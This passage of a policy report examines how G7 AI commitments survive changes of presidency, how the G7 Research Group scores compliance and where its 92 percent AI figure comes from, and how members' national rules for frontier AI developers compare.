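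Working groups help because they meet under every presidency and give officials somewhere to report back. When the G7 digital ministers discussed the reporting framework's pilot in October 2024, they also asked the OECD to follow up a separate project on digital identity and report to the working group. This gave the project a place on the next chair's agenda. The finance track's Cyber Expert Group has lasted since 2015 in much the same way. But the presidency organises these meetings, so a chair with no interest in a subject can leave it until the end of the agenda.

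A former chair can also keep its own project going. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024, four months after handing over the presidency, and was still recruiting members in 2026. Japan didn't need the other G7 members' money or much of their attention to do this. At Kananaskis, the leaders listed the Friends Group among the initiatives they would use to help developing countries, so Japan's work also got some support from a later chair.

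Filer warns that when one country is the main funder of a small group, that country may capture the agenda. GPAI had a related problem because it depended on Canada and France. A project that relies on one sponsor country can also end after an election there.

Repeated endorsement has kept at least one other digital project going. Japan introduced "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should move easily between countries that protect it, during its 2019 presidency of the G20. The G7 endorsed it under the British and German presidencies, and Canada tried to put it into practice in 2025, according to the Italian research institute IAI. A leader can endorse a project in one sentence, and the endorsement lets officials in eight administrations justify working on it.

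Leaving a commitment out of later leaders' texts matters less when somebody already has the staff and budget to carry it out. The leaders left the Hiroshima process out of every text at Evian, less than three weeks after the OECD had launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, and the reports still came out in October. The leaders also left their 2024 promise to coordinate their AI institutes out of the 2025 text, but the institutes continued to test models together.

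Administrative work has survived changes of chair much better than decision-making has. OECD staff can collect reports under the existing code, but changing it requires every member's agreement. The code has stayed the same since 2023, through three further presidencies, despite the G7's promise to update it. The effort to persuade more developers to sign up also weakened once AI adoption became the priority. Permanent staff, the usual remedy for the G7's lack of continuity, would probably help with only part of the problem, because they could draft a new version of the code every year but the leaders would still have to want one.

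A change of government can hurt compliance more than a change of chair. By December 2024 the United States had scored 95 percent for compliance with 20 promises from that year's summit. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) put its score on the same promises at 75 percent by May 2025, four months into the Trump administration. Every other member's score rose or stayed the same. The US score fell mostly on subjects such as climate, energy and development. The United States still got full marks on the two promises that Kirton classes as being about AI, which suggests that AI was less partisan than climate, or that those two promises were easy to keep.

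### The American presidency of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 chair on 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have published its plans for AI. Kirton predicted in December 2025 that technology, with AI at its core, and energy would be central to the summit President Trump hosts. That is plausible, since Trump chose technology, energy and the economy as priorities for the American G20 presidency in 2026. But the summit could give AI a great deal of attention without discussing limits on frontier models, as happened at Kananaskis.

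The last American presidency of the G7, in 2020, is a limited guide because the pandemic forced the summit online. Still, the United States joined GPAI that year, dropping its earlier opposition after the founders agreed that it would not make policy. This suggests that an American chair can accept an international AI project if it creates no rules for American companies and helps the United States compete with China.

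Some of the present work will probably continue whatever the chair does. The OECD has the staff to run the reporting framework, Japan sponsors the Friends Group, and the United Kingdom coordinates the network of testing institutes. The finance ministers approved crisis exercises on AI in October 2026, and the Cyber Expert Group has run similar exercises for years. American banks would benefit from the exercises too, so the Treasury has little reason to cancel them.

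Unfinished decisions are at greater risk. G7 members have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident or whether to set up the high-level group that the digital ministers discussed in October. Both decisions need a chair who will call meetings and press for an answer. If the United States isn't interested, the next chance will come when the United Kingdom takes over as chair in January 2028, 14 months after the ministers' discussion.

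An American chair also has an advantage that Canada and France lacked, because its proposals would start with the support of the country where most frontier developers are based. The other presidencies had to guess what Washington would accept, and they often asked for less as a result. Washington has already agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, so it may see value in a similar arrangement with its allies. It could also offer the other members access to American models on terms that suit American companies. Those members could refuse, since the G7 works by consensus, but they would be negotiating over an American draft.

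France still has until 31 December to protect some of this work. The most useful step would be to ask the OECD to draft a definition of an incident and report to the digital working group during 2027. The request would commit nobody to a rule, and because the work would already be under way, the American chair would have to stop it deliberately.

### How the G7 Research Group scores a promise

The group gives each member one of three scores for a promise: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. It then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, on a scale where −1 is 0 percent, 0 is 50 percent and +1 is 100 percent.

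In 2024 the leaders promised to try to make AI promote inclusion and equal opportunities for workers. Rudolph and MacKellar scored France 0 and the other seven members +1, for an average of 0.875. That converts to (0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 93.75 percent, which they report as 94 percent.

The same percentage can describe different results. A score of 75 percent could mean that four members complied fully and four partially, or that six complied fully and two did nothing. A promise would get 50 percent if every member half kept it, or if half the members kept it and half broke it. A score of 75 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that members kept three quarters of their promises, or that three quarters of them kept one.

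The standard for full marks also varies with the promise. For the promise on AI at work, a government needed four "strong actions", which could include funding research on how AI will change jobs, adding AI to school lessons or helping to lead an international summit. One to three strong actions earned a partial score. The analysts were supposed to check that some of these actions promoted inclusion, but they didn't measure whether AI had made anyone's working life fairer. A large government with many ministries will usually take four such actions in a year, even if the communiqué has no influence on what it does.

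The scores do not show that the G7 caused the actions either. Under the Global Governance Program's manual, governments should make a conscious effort, but a promise fulfilled by chance can still count because strict causality isn't required. This is sensible, because the volunteers work from public sources and can rarely find out why a minister funded a programme.

A government that acted quietly can score worse than it deserves, because a member gets −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence that it acted. Scores also vary between summits, averaging 96 percent for the promises made in 2023 and 80 percent for those made in 2025.

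Hosting a summit does not guarantee a good score for keeping its promises. Japan, the 2023 host, tied with Italy for the lowest score on that summit's promises, while Canada, the 2025 host, came second on that year's.

### Where the 92 percent comes from

Kirton reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI promises has averaged 92 percent across four scores, well above their 78 percent average on all subjects.

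| Summit | Promise assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research results and best practices | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" | 94% |
| 2023 | Tell ministers to establish the Hiroshima process for discussions on generative AI | 100% |

The average is (75 + 100 + 94 + 100) ÷ 4 = 92.25 percent. It covers only four of the 127 commitments, so one different score would have changed it a lot. If the 2019 promise had scored 50, the average would have been 80 percent. Scott's average for all digital subjects is 74 percent, based on 22 assessments.

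None of the four promises required a government to regulate a developer or test a model. The 2018 promise was about retraining workers, and the 2023 promise was an instruction to hold discussions by the end of the year. Ministers held those discussions and went far beyond the promise by producing the code, but the score would have been the same without it.

Two of the scores are also hard to check. The *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou 2019) does not include the reskilling promise among its 20 topics, though it scores a similar promise from the main communiqué at 100 percent. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni 2024) does not include the Hiroshima promise among its 20, and the only digital promise it covers, on trust in the digital ecosystem, scored 94 percent. The G7 Research Group probably did assess the Hiroshima promise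 separately, because Scott gives 97 percent for all digital promises in 2023, which is the average of 94 and 100. The group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) does include the promise on sharing research.

Five more scores are now available. Rudolph and MacKellar assessed two of the 2024 promises that Kirton classes as AI, on equal opportunities at work and on digital divides, and both scored 94 percent. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed three promises from the 2025 AI statement. Helping small firms adopt AI and using AI in energy systems each scored 88 percent, and closing digital divides scored 94 percent. The average of all nine scores is still 92 percent.

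The extra scores make the average more reliable, but they do not cover frontier models. Two of the five are about digital divides, which a government can narrow by paying for rural broadband. None of the nine concerns dangerous capabilities, independent testing, the theft of model weights or incident reporting. The 92 percent is therefore not evidence that the G7's rules for frontier models work well or badly.

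The way the group chose the promises makes it risky to apply their average to the rest. It tries to pick important promises that represent the whole summit, but the manual also lets it prefer ones that members can carry out within a year and for which reliable information exists. The 2024 summit produced 469 commitments, and the analysts had only 20 places, which also had to cover Ukraine, food, health and migration. Two promises they passed over, on coordinating the national AI institutes and on a brand for companies that report on the code, would have been more informative about frontier AI. The OECD did create the brand, and the institutes ran joint tests.

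The code is addressed to companies, but the yearly scores measure what governments do, so they leave out the most important question, which is whether companies follow the code. When companies and other private actors do what leaders asked, the manual calls it "second-order compliance", but the scores do not include it. The OECD's reports partly fill this gap, but the OECD does not check their substance.

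Scott suggests that leaders should make more commitments on AI to improve compliance. That could work if the commitments were specific, but leaders could just as easily raise both the number of commitments and the compliance score by promising more discussions.

Countries can get a top score for keeping a G20 promise without adopting common rules. In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gives Canada, China, France and Germany the top score of +1 on this promise. China and Germany regulate AI very differently, and the promise didn't require either of them to change.

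### The members' own rules

Comparing national rules is a better way to tell whether the G7 has brought its members closer together. The table covers the measures that matter most for frontier developers.

| Jurisdiction | Main measures | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Binding, with fines |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025, and guidelines for business | The law sets no fines for developers |
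| United States, federal | Executive orders, export controls, a voluntary framework and the September 2026 accord | Mostly voluntary, but the government can restrict exports |
| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding, with civil penalties |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, and tests by the AI Security Institute | The tests depend on companies' consent |
| Canada | Voluntary code of 2023 for generative AI | Voluntary |

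The EU imposes the broadest duties. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

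In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as AI in hiring, by up to 16 months. Kirton describes this as a delay to the Act's implementation. The proposal didn't change the starting date for the main duties on general-purpose models, so it mattered much more to employers that buy hiring tools than to OpenAI or Mistral.

Japan's AI law relies almost entirely on encouragement. It set up a government headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and says that companies should cooperate with public policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice. The law has no penalties for developers that ignore it, though companies that care about their reputation in Japan will probably listen.

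American rules come from both the states and the federal government, which disagree about regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law similar to California's, in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The federal government prefers voluntary promises, but its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that it can act more abruptly than any European regulator.

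Britain and Canada both considered binding rules but did not enact them. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models but delayed its bill. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

These rules increasingly cover the same subjects. Most address testing, documentation, security and incidents, and Kirton sees members converging on risk-based regulation, responsibility and transparency. But enforcement still differs, so a developer that doesn't test its model can be fined in the EU but may only receive advice in Japan.

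### Did the G7 shape these rules?

Japan offers the best evidence that the G7 has influenced national policy. Its guidelines for business, published in April 2024, tell developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima code, and its 2025 law directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Yet Japan led the negotiations on the code, and one of the ministries responsible for the guidelines also ran the Hiroshima process. The G7 text may have given Japanese policy international backing more than it changed it.

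The EU's binding rules on AI had mostly domestic causes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit, and lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models as those models spread. Some members of the European Parliament credited the G7 code with inspiring parts of the text. The Act also requires officials to take international approaches into account when they help companies write codes of practice, so the G7 code could influence those too. But the EU would almost certainly have had binding rules without the G7 code.

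Influence has run mostly from the American federal government to the G7, because the drafters of the G7 code built on promises that companies had already made at the White House. California's law grew out of state politics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators then wrote a narrower one. The law requires developers to explain how they use international standards, so G7 ideas could one day reach California through bodies such as ISO.

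Canada published its voluntary code in September 2023, a month before the G7 finished its own. The two codes have much in common, and Canadian officials were working on both at the time, so it is hard to say which shaped the other.

Governments sometimes make the G7's influence look larger than it is. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists the EU's AI Continent Action Plan among the measures that carry out the roadmap from Kananaskis, but the Commission published that plan in April 2025, two months before the summit. The list also includes the €7.3 billion Horizon Europe research programme for 2025, only part of which goes to AI. These programmes serve the roadmap's aims, but the roadmap can't have caused them.

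South Korea is outside the G7, but its national law requires more of developers of the largest models than Canada's or Japan's does. Its AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, requires them to assess and reduce risks. South Korea belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group, so the code may have helped its legislators decide what to cover. But if the code were a strong cause of binding rules, the countries that wrote it should have been at least as likely as South Korea to adopt them.
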